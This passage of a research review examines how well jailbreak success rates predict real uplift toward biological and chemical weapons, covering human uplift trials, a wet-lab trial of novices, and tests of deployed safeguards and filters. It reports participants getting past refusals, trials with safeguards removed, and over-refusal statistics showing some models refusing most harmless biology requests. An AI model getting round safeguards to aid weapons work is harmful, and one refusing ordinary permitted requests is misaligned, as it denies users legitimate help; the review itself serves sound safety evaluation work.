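The differences between datasets matter as much as the average. If almost all of a benchmark's successes are valid, its success rate can be a fair guide to the number of usable answers, but no single reduction will correct every benchmark's rate. The rejections also come from another automated judge, which accepted 42% of the deliberately misleading answers. Wu and colleagues found that it also passed instructions such as "tighten until secure", which are true and in the right order but too vague to follow.

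Checking the answers directly also doesn't show whether a wrong answer is due to the jailbreak or the model never knew the right one. To tell which, researchers need the same model's answers to the same harmful requests without a jailbreak. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to helpful-only models for this purpose. They also suggest testing on harmful tasks whose results can be checked reliably, such as cybersecurity tasks.

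## Trials of planning and computer tasks

Checking a jailbroken answer against a reference shows whether it is correct, but not whether anyone can use it. Uplift trials test whether human participants can use a model's help to complete a task. In studies of weapons, participants usually write a plan, answer difficult questions or do some work on a computer. The results of trials published since 2024 range from no detectable uplift to a fourfold improvement, but the trials provide little information about how often participants got past a safeguard.

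### How an uplift trial works

In a between-subjects trial, researchers assign each participant to one group, called an arm, usually at random. In a within-subjects trial, each person does some tasks with the model and others without it. This prevents differences in ability between people from affecting the comparison, though practice on the early tasks may help with later ones.

The control arm usually gets ordinary internet access. It has become harder to keep AI out of that access, because search engines now show AI-written summaries and participants can open a chatbot at home. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists this contamination among the main threats to such trials. If some of the control arm secretly uses a model, the measured uplift will usually be too small.

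Experts then mark the work against a rubric without knowing which arm produced it. Researchers cannot blind the participants, because there is no placebo for a chatbot. People in the control arm know they lack a useful tool and may give up sooner.

The researchers must also decide whether to leave the safeguards on. A trial with a helpful-only model measures uplift as if the safeguards had already been bypassed, while results with the public version depend on how often it refuses and how good the participants are at getting around refusals. A trial with both versions and an internet-only arm would show how much uplift the safeguards remove.

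Early trials found little uplift. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) review them in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* before reporting a much larger trial at Amazon. In a RAND study published in 2024, 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. The quality of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.64, which means that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time). The models dated from the summer of 2023, and a trial with 15 teams could easily miss a real effect. OpenAI's 2024 trial, with 50 experts and 50 students, found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

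Neither trial was designed to compare levels of protection. A 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts may have compared them, since Gupta and colleagues list it as having three arms and using both a protected and a helpful-only version of Claude 3. It found no significant uplift, so there was no clear effect for the safeguards to reduce.

### Novices with several models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect. The study, by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions to programming problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

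Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program, were randomly assigned to work with or without models and usually did one long computer task each. People in the model arm could consult several public models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. The control arm used web search without AI summaries.

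Accuracy with the models was 4.16 times the control arm's (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The figure is a ratio of odds, where

odds = accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)

After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, an uplift of 12 percentage points, or about three and a half times as many correct answers.

The effect varied between tasks. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. On a long virology design task, the control arm scored 58.2% and the model arm 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. Both arms had received the key scientific paper for that task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' advantage in finding information. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right source, and would be smaller for anyone who already had that source.

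Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. In virology troubleshooting, for example, the experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90, so the comparison does not show that a model brings a novice to an expert's level.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with models scored 25.3%. The novices may have asked poor questions or overruled good answers. They were also overconfident. Those who reported 100% confidence scored about 45% with models and 35% without. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

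This gap limits how well jailbreak scores could predict uplift, even if the judge marked every answer correctly. The scores would measure the model's own accuracy, which was twice the novices' on the molecular biology questions. If people learned to use the models better, uplift would rise without any change in the models or the bypass rate.

The confidence interval is well above 1, so the overall result is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how far the result applies to other people, because only ten participants answered the written questions, which made up six of the eight task sets. A few of them also found some test questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early.

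### What the 89.6% figure measures

Zhang and colleagues also state that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting dual-use information (information with both legitimate and harmful uses) despite safeguards. This figure is neither a survey result nor the rate at which participants bypassed safeguards.

After each task, participants wrote at least a paragraph about how it had gone. The suggested topics included getting stuck and finding a model unhelpful, misleading or frustrating, but did not include safeguards. A language model then labelled the notes, using "jailbreak difficulty" when someone described struggling with refusals or filters. It applied that label in 10.4% of cases. The remaining 89.6% includes people who never mentioned safeguards.

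The unit of analysis is also unclear. The percentages for the model arm match fractions of 77 (8 out of 77 is 10.4%), but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the study probably labeled each person's work on each task set separately.

A participant who didn't mention safeguards may never have met a refusal, may have got past one easily, or may have switched to another model and not thought it worth mentioning. Suppose that in 60 of the 77 cases the models never refused, in nine the participant easily got past a refusal, and in eight the participant struggled. The study would report 89.6% (69 of 77), but only nine of the 17 people who met a safeguard would have got past it easily.

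Many of the questions gave the models little reason to refuse. The virology troubleshooting test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a later version of it. But when Zhang and colleagues ran four models by themselves on the long virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. A participant who was refused could ask another model.

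The labels also look unreliable. They record "LLM refusal" for 24.7% of cases in the model arm and 22.1% in the control arm, even though control participants were not supposed to have a model that could refuse.

The figure suggests that safeguards seldom got in the way enough for people to complain, even when asked what had frustrated them. Together with the accuracy results, it shows that novices can get substantial help on dual-use questions from public models with safeguards on. Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use. To support that, they would need an arm with the safeguards off, because the uplift might have been even larger without them.

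### Expert-level instruction without uplift

In a trial published in July 2026, Amazon tested a model in the domains of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before releasing it. Gupta and colleagues recruited people with a little relevant education but no degree in the field. They report 527 "usable red teams" in one place and 527 participants in another, but the group sizes add up to 531. Each team seems to have been one person, who wrote a plan for a fictional attacker with a limited budget.

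Each domain had three groups. One planned for six hours without the model, then revised the plan with it in a second session of four hours. Another only planned without the model, and the third had the model from the start. This let the researchers measure both "generative uplift", the model's effect on plans written from scratch, and "revisionist uplift", its effect on existing plans. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, some of the improvement in the revised plans could come from the four extra hours.

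At least two technical experts and two specialists in attackers' operations graded each plan. Facilitators removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" so graders could not tell who had used the model. The study counted uplift as "material" if the model improved at least one measure by 10% or more of its scale, with a statistically significant gain in both new and revised plans.

The experts also rated the model's instruction. The table shows how often they judged it at least as good as an expert's, and how many of the plans made with the model involved interactive technical instruction.

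| Domain | Expert-level ratings | Technical instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 97.8% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 96.0% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 96.0% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 97.0% | No |

The chemical and radiological trials scored almost the same on both measures of the model's output, but only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The output ratings come only from people who had the model, so they cannot show what the same people would have managed with a search engine. A judge in a jailbreak benchmark has the same limitation. Expert-level instruction adds little if participants can find it elsewhere, or if it covers steps that were not holding them back. The paper does not establish which of these explains the chemical result.

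"No material uplift" is also a weaker finding than "no uplift". In the chemical domain, the model improved the operational side of revised plans, but not by enough in both comparisons to meet the rule. The paper does not state whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, refusals could explain some of the null results.

After the trial, Amazon updated the content filter and trained the model on adversarial examples aimed at the uplift it had found. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested under the same framework. They give no figures, so uplift may have almost disappeared or only fallen from just above the thresholds to just below them.

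Of these studies, this retest comes closest to the comparison that could validate jailbreak success as a surrogate. Amazon measured uplift before and after changing the safeguards. If it had also published the attack success rate before and after, the changes in uplift and attack success would have given one point on the graph that medical researchers use to compare effects across trials.

### Trials with the safeguards removed

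Anthropic has run several trials in which participants did not need to jailbreak a model. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one that gave people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten people and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trials at six other developers, apparently not counting OpenAI's in 2024.

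Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and those with the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high, according to the figures Gupta and colleagues cite. Their plans also contained fewer critical failures (errors serious enough to make a plan fail). Anthropic gave Opus 4 stricter protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

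Neither model had safeguards, so the bypass rate was effectively 100% for both. Yet if both ratios use the same control score, Opus 4 raised that score by more than twice as much as Sonnet 4 did. The size of the gap is uncertain because the groups were so small, but a jailbreak success rate cannot detect this kind of difference between models.

Anthropic set a harder task in a later trial, reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the developer's report on the model's abilities and safety). Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. The rubric listed 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

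| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists who used Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. The trial used a helpful-only version of the model, so removing every refusal was not enough to produce a working protocol. The model also did about as well alone as with a biologist, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found with novices.

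In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop scenarios for a biological catastrophe. The graders judged that no plan was both highly uplifted by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that when a participant proposed an idea that could not work, the model sometimes elaborated on it without questioning it. Such a conversation would probably score high on a jailbreak benchmark, because the model complies fully and in detail.

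Separately, Anthropic asked over a dozen specialists to probe the model. Several concluded that it helped users most in the fields they knew least about, but one warned that people may be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. A participant's opinion of how much a model helped is therefore poor evidence of uplift.

### A new model against an existing one

Most of these trials compare a model with the internet. Reflection AI, which released its open-weight model Beam in 2026, compared it with another model to find out whether Beam would add to the risk from models that anyone could already download. It gave ten people Beam and ten people Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. None of the participants had a scientific education, and none had studied another field beyond undergraduate level. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using only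 the model they were given.

The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was zero in both groups because nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi K3 scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, and without that person the group's average would fall to about 1.1.

Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial cannot establish this, because it had no control group without AI. The task was also poorly suited to detecting small improvements, since 17 of 20 people scored zero. The result is weak evidence that Beam was no more helpful than Kimi K3 on this task.

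The same report measured how often the two models refuse high-risk biology requests when no jailbreak is used. Beam refused 64.6% of them and Kimi K3 at most 35.9%, so the model that refused more also gave less help in the trial. We would expect this from a good surrogate, but the comparison covers only two models, and the difference in help depends mostly on one person. Kimi K3 also scored about ten points higher than Beam on two of the report's four tests of biology knowledge, which could equally explain the difference in help.

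### What the trials recorded about bypass

None of the five main trials varied the safeguards between its arms.

| Trial | Difference between the arms | Safeguards | Evidence on bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Access to models | On | Labels on participants' notes |
| Gupta and colleagues | Access to a model | Unclear | None; a retest with new safeguards has no published figures |
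| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Access to a model, and which one | Off | None needed |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocol trial | Access to a model, and which one | Off for Mythos Preview | None needed |
| Reflection AI | Which model | No mention of removing them | Refusal rates from a separate test |

These trials differ too much to combine with published jailbreak success rates in a test for correlation. The 4.16 figure is a ratio of odds on questions with fixed answers, 2.53 is a ratio of rubric scores, and Amazon reports whether a gain passed a threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer tasks and laboratory work.

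Developers also measure uplift against different baselines. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card defines uplift relative to the tools available in 2023, while Reflection AI compares Beam with a model already available in 2026. The same model could therefore show substantial uplift by Anthropic's standard and none by Reflection AI's.

### Graded plans are surrogates too

Uplift trials arguably replace one surrogate with another, since a plan can get a high mark without leading to a successful attack. Anthropic itself calls text-based trials "imperfect proxies" because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Gupta and colleagues also note that nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success were forecasts.

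The objection is correct, but a graded plan is still closer to harm than a jailbreak is. A difference in grades between the trial arms reflects most of the conditions that must hold for a bypass to lead to harm, though not whether the person could carry out the plan or would want to.

The way researchers combine grades can still mislead. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, so the whole plan has a 7.8% chance. A model that raises one step to 90% would exceed Amazon's 10% threshold for that step, but would raise the chance for the whole plan only to 11.7%. A model that raises every step to 68% would miss the threshold on each step, but would raise the chance for the whole plan to 14.5%. The second model helps more, but its gain of 6.7 points for the whole plan is also below the threshold.

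Graders may also reward polish. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, people with access to models wrote longer but slightly less clear responses. Amazon tried to limit this problem by telling its experts not to mark down brief plans that covered the necessary steps. Questions with fixed answers avoid the problem, but answering them is even less like carrying out an attack than writing a plan is.

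Small trials can miss real effects, and they tend to overestimate the significant effects they do find. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05. Judging by its confidence interval, the overall result of Zhang and colleagues would easily meet that stricter threshold. Reflection AI states that its result is not statistically significant.

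Larger samples would make the estimates more precise, but the trials would still measure planning rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A model may improve a plan in ways that don't matter in practice, or it may add nothing to the plan but help someone work out why an experiment failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* therefore recommends measuring planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, which requires trials in a real laboratory.

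## Trials in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a biology laboratory to complete five tasks. About half had only the internet. The others also had the best public language models of the time, with the safety classifiers switched off. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that few people in either group finished the main sequence of tasks, and that the models made no significant difference to how many did.

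### Eight weeks without a teacher

No participant had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant methods. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science, so they were novices at laboratory work but not necessarily at biology. Participants took a four-hour course on using language models, and the researchers then randomly assigned 77 of them to the model group and 76 to the control group. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

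The tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they model the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the researchers used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

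The researchers blocked AI tools for the control group, including AI summaries in search engines. Four control participants said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including new ones released during the trial. Hong and colleagues say that the classifiers were off but do not say that the models were helpful-only, so the models may still have had some training to refuse requests.

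### Nine people finished

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing the completion rate by three-quarters or increasing it more than two and a half times. The uplift, measured as the difference between the two rates, was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

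With only nine completions, one or two people could change the direction of the result, so this null result does not show that uplift was zero. If two more people in the model group had finished, the group's completion rate would have been 7.8% and the ratio 1.18.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12.3%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised completion to about 17.4%.

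The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. The top of the interval, 6.9 points, is far below the 21.6 points the researchers had planned for, and below what most outsiders expected. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecasts were 12% completion without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, while "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8% and 16%.

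### Single tasks and partial progress

More people succeeded at single tasks than at the whole sequence, and the model group did better on four of the five.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
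| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, where the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059). The model group also succeeded about six days sooner on average and with fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). That comparison is weaker than it looks because attendance may have depended on how well people were doing, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests.

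Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these steps, the share of people who got that far was larger in the model group than in the comparison group. The results for steps in the same task are related, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. In an analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the estimated probability that models helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

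After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This is higher than the raw ratio of 0.79 because the estimate also used the better results from the other tasks.

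The completion rates also depended heavily on a few able people. If success at each core task had been independent of success at the others, the rates in the table imply that about 1% of the control group and 2% of the model group would have finished all three. In fact, 6.6% of the control group and 5.2% of the model group did, partly because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start virus production, and probably also because the same people tended to do well at every task. The main outcome may therefore be a poor measure of how much the models helped an average participant.

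### What access to answers was worth

The control group got no help from a model, just as if a perfect safeguard had been in place. If the models refused nothing, the trial compared a bypass rate of 100% with one of 0%. That gives one point on a graph of effects on the surrogate against effects on the outcome.

On that reading, a perfect safeguard would have raised completion of the core tasks from 5.2% to 6.6%, a small difference that could easily be chance. Even at the end of the confidence interval most favourable to the safeguard, it would have prevented 6.9 completions per 100 novices. If the effect is proportional to the bypass rate, each ten-point cut in that rate would then prevent fewer than one completion per 100 novices. In cell culture, the estimate is about 1.4 successes prevented per 100 novices for each ten-point cut, with an upper limit of 2.8. The same drop in jailbreak success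 can therefore have quite different practical value on two tasks in the same laboratory.

One data point cannot establish a correlation, and the trial had no group using models with their normal protections. Any remaining refusals would also put the true bypass rate below 100%. But for these novices and models, removing the classifiers did not by itself produce large practical success, so it would have been wrong to infer large uplift from a high attack success rate.

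### Why computer tasks showed larger gains

Novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues had about four times the odds of answering biology questions correctly when they used models. The corresponding odds ratios in the Active Site trial were 0.78 for the core sequence and 1.79 for cell culture. Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

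Part of the gap between the two results comes from how each study measured success. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of questions that people answered correctly, so an improvement on any question counted. Active Site's main outcome required success at three tasks in succession, so a person who improved at two and failed the third counted as a failure. But the models' effect on most single laboratory tasks was also modest.

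Much laboratory skill, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and find it hard to put into words. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that text can only describe. Among professionals, too, AI seems to help less with hands-on work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

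Tacit skill is not a complete explanation, though. Experts had expected cell culture to be hard because it depends on tacit skill, yet more than half of the control group managed it, and it was the task with the clearest sign of uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse require only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals may rely too much on attackers' inexperience. Automation could weaken the barrier further. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes experiments in which a laboratory robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model.

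**Wrong answers.** The models did worst on molecular cloning, part of which is planning on a computer. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, draws on the participants' conversations and notebooks. Of the 77 people in the model group, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis had counted 56 of them as requesting the right ones. But many had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones.

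Rodriguez and colleagues counted only 29 of the 60 as having a workable plan in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a 41% success rate for the practical part of the task. If the other 31 had also had workable plans and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 of the 77 people (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate is probably too high, because people who noticed a model's mistakes may also have been better at the practical work. But it suggests that bad advice, as well as clumsy technique, kept the success rate down.

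Hong and colleagues found that the model group submitted its first requests for cloning materials sooner than the control group, but requested the correct materials at a similar rate. A jailbreak judge that scored answers on how specific and convincing they were might well have passed the plans that failed.

**Getting good answers out of a model.** Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than newer models do. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writes in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that trials like this measure a model's abilities combined with people's ability to use them. If participants were slow to learn how to use the models, the trial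 would understate what practised users could do.

However, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit. Over the eight weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

Some participants may have run out of time, which could explain why the model group got further through the tasks without finishing more of them. The researchers also released some tasks late, and RNA quantification was available only from session 23. A longer trial might have let more participants finish, but it would also have given the control group more time to catch up.

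Exam questions usually come with the relevant facts already selected, but in a laboratory a beginner has to notice that something is wrong and describe it before a model can help. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* says that benchmarks built from the charts and images in scientific papers may likewise leave out the failed experiments and conflicting observations of everyday work.

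The trial does not show how much each of these reasons contributed. Participants chose which task to work on and when, so even the differences between tasks may partly reflect those choices. Hong and colleagues also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some procedures and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project. Someone working alone would face those obstacles too, and models might or might not help with them.

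### A pilot with ten people

A smaller trial found better results among participants who had an AI model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Each person had two attempts at a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had the internet alone, and five also had OpenAI's o1.

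| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The 40-percentage-point difference in the first row could be due to chance. If o1 had no effect and four of the ten people were going to finish anyway, chance would favour the o1 group by at least this much about 26% of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck, so the results do not show what people could do without that help.

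The gap halved when people could try again, because two more people in the control group succeeded but only one more in the o1 group did. Some of the uplift measured in a short trial may therefore be speed. The same may be true of cell culture in the Active Site trial, where people with models needed less time and fewer attempts. Speed matters if an attacker has a deadline or scarce materials, but less if the attacker can keep trying for a year.

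Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that observing how people use an AI system matters as much as counting their successes. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and it kept telling volunteers to press a red button that didn't exist. The o1 model largely avoided this error, but reading its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggest that, because users depend on practical details like these, developers could add a safeguard by having models refuse to explain how to operate common laboratory equipment. A benchmark of plainly harmful requests would miss most of this safeguard's effect, because the questions it blocks look harmless.

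### Models have improved since 2025

Both trials used models that are now well out of date. According to METR, four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and several generations have followed. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with newer models. The Active Site result therefore constrains estimates of how much uplift novices could get in mid-2025, but not of how much they can get now.

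There are good reasons to expect more. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that spoiled participants' cloning plans. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons. Anthropic does this as a precaution, based on other kinds of test that don't measure what novices achieve in a laboratory.

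If newer models give correct plans where older ones gave wrong ones, each successful jailbreak helps a user more, even if the success rate stays the same.

Newer models still make mistakes in laboratory planning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to published procedures during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Even the best of ten attempts did not come close to the maximum score. This is another computer test, so it shows that the models' advice can be wrong but not how much the errors would hold a novice back.

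After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that about 7% of people with access to models would finish the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had greatly overestimated the models the first time and may have overcorrected. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check what benchmarks seem to show. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four spent more than a year setting it up and running it. He considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

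## Safeguards and recorded misuse in deployed models

The Active Site trial gave participants models with the safety classifiers switched off. Most people use models with the safeguards on, so the help they get depends on what the safeguards block, alter and let through. Tests of deployed safeguards mostly count refusals. Developers' records of misuse describe real harm but seldom show whether anyone got past a refusal.

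### Which safeguard stopped the request

The company that runs a deployed model may block a request, the model may refuse it, and a business that has built a product on the model may then filter the answer. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) separates refusals by the provider from the actions of later filters, which can allow an answer, add a warning, remove part of it or refuse. Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results between one arrangement of safeguards and another. The study had no human participants, so it does not measure what a person can accomplish.

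Let P be 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 otherwise, and let D be 1 if a later filter steps in on a request that reaches it. Then

intervention = P + (1 − P) × D

Mahato compares how often the system intervenes on risky requests and on matched harmless ones. The difference, called selectivity, is exactly the sum of a part due to the provider and a part due to the later filter. The filter cannot undo a refusal by the provider, so the system's intervention rate cannot fall below the provider's refusal rate, which was 33.1% with Claude Opus 4.8 on one set of legitimate biology questions.

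In a test with 47 matched pairs of risky and harmless requests, two of six combinations of model and filter met the standard that Mahato had set in advance. Both used Claude Opus 4.5, and the provider had refused all 47 risky requests and 21 of the harmless ones before they reached either filter. Those refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points and left no risky requests for the filters to catch. One filter added nothing, and the other reduced selectivity by 4.3 points by intervening on two more harmless requests. Someone who saw only the final results would have credited the filters with the provider's refusals.

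### What remains in a filtered answer

If a filter removes part of an answer, a benchmark may record the answer as "redacted". That label doesn't show what the reader can still learn. The filter might have deleted the one essential step, or a sentence that anyone could find in a textbook. To tell the difference, a tester needs a verifier, meaning a person or program that reads the delivered text and judges how much useful content is left.

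Mahato tested language models from three families as automated verifiers. Some test answers had content added, content deleted, or the text rewritten in the same format, so Mahato knew in advance whether and how each score should change. To qualify, a verifier had to get the direction right at least 90% of the time overall and 80% of the time on its worst criterion. None qualified. When the models scored several criteria together, they were right between 36.1% and 59.4% of the time overall and between 0% and 21.8% of the time on the worst criterion.

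In a follow-up with 240 edited answers, asking about one criterion at a time raised accuracy by 8.3 points, and asking for a ranked category instead of a number on a continuous scale raised it by 10.8 points. But the edits came from templates that tested only the ability to notice a missing passage, which is easier than knowing whether a user needed it.

This gap matters for using jailbreak success as a surrogate because some safeguards work by making answers worse. To measure that effect, researchers must compare the same answer before and after the safeguard acts, and these verifiers failed at that comparison.

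Models with no added filter also often give partly helpful answers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 19 models 141 requests for computational protein design, in 47 sets of three. Each set asked for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" target such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Other language models sorted the answers by how far they complied.

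Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests and partially answered at least 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17.0% and partially answered 64.3%. DeepSeek R1 refused none and partially answered 36.2%. Counting only refusals would class all these partial answers as full compliance. Only 32.4% of the partial answers from the nine models came with a safety-related reason, so many may have been incomplete because the model lacked information or ability.

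### Refusing more and refusing better

Weidener and colleagues argue that refusal rates rank models wrongly. They prefer Youden's J, the difference between a model's refusal rates for dual-use and harmless requests. The table gives the results for five models.

| Model | All requests refused | Harmless refused | Dual-use refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |
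| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 points |

Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests, but it refused harmless and dual-use requests at nearly the same rate. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but had the largest gap between the two rates. The refusal rate rose by about 16 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, but none of the additional refusals were of dual-use requests, because Opus 4.6 already refused all of those.

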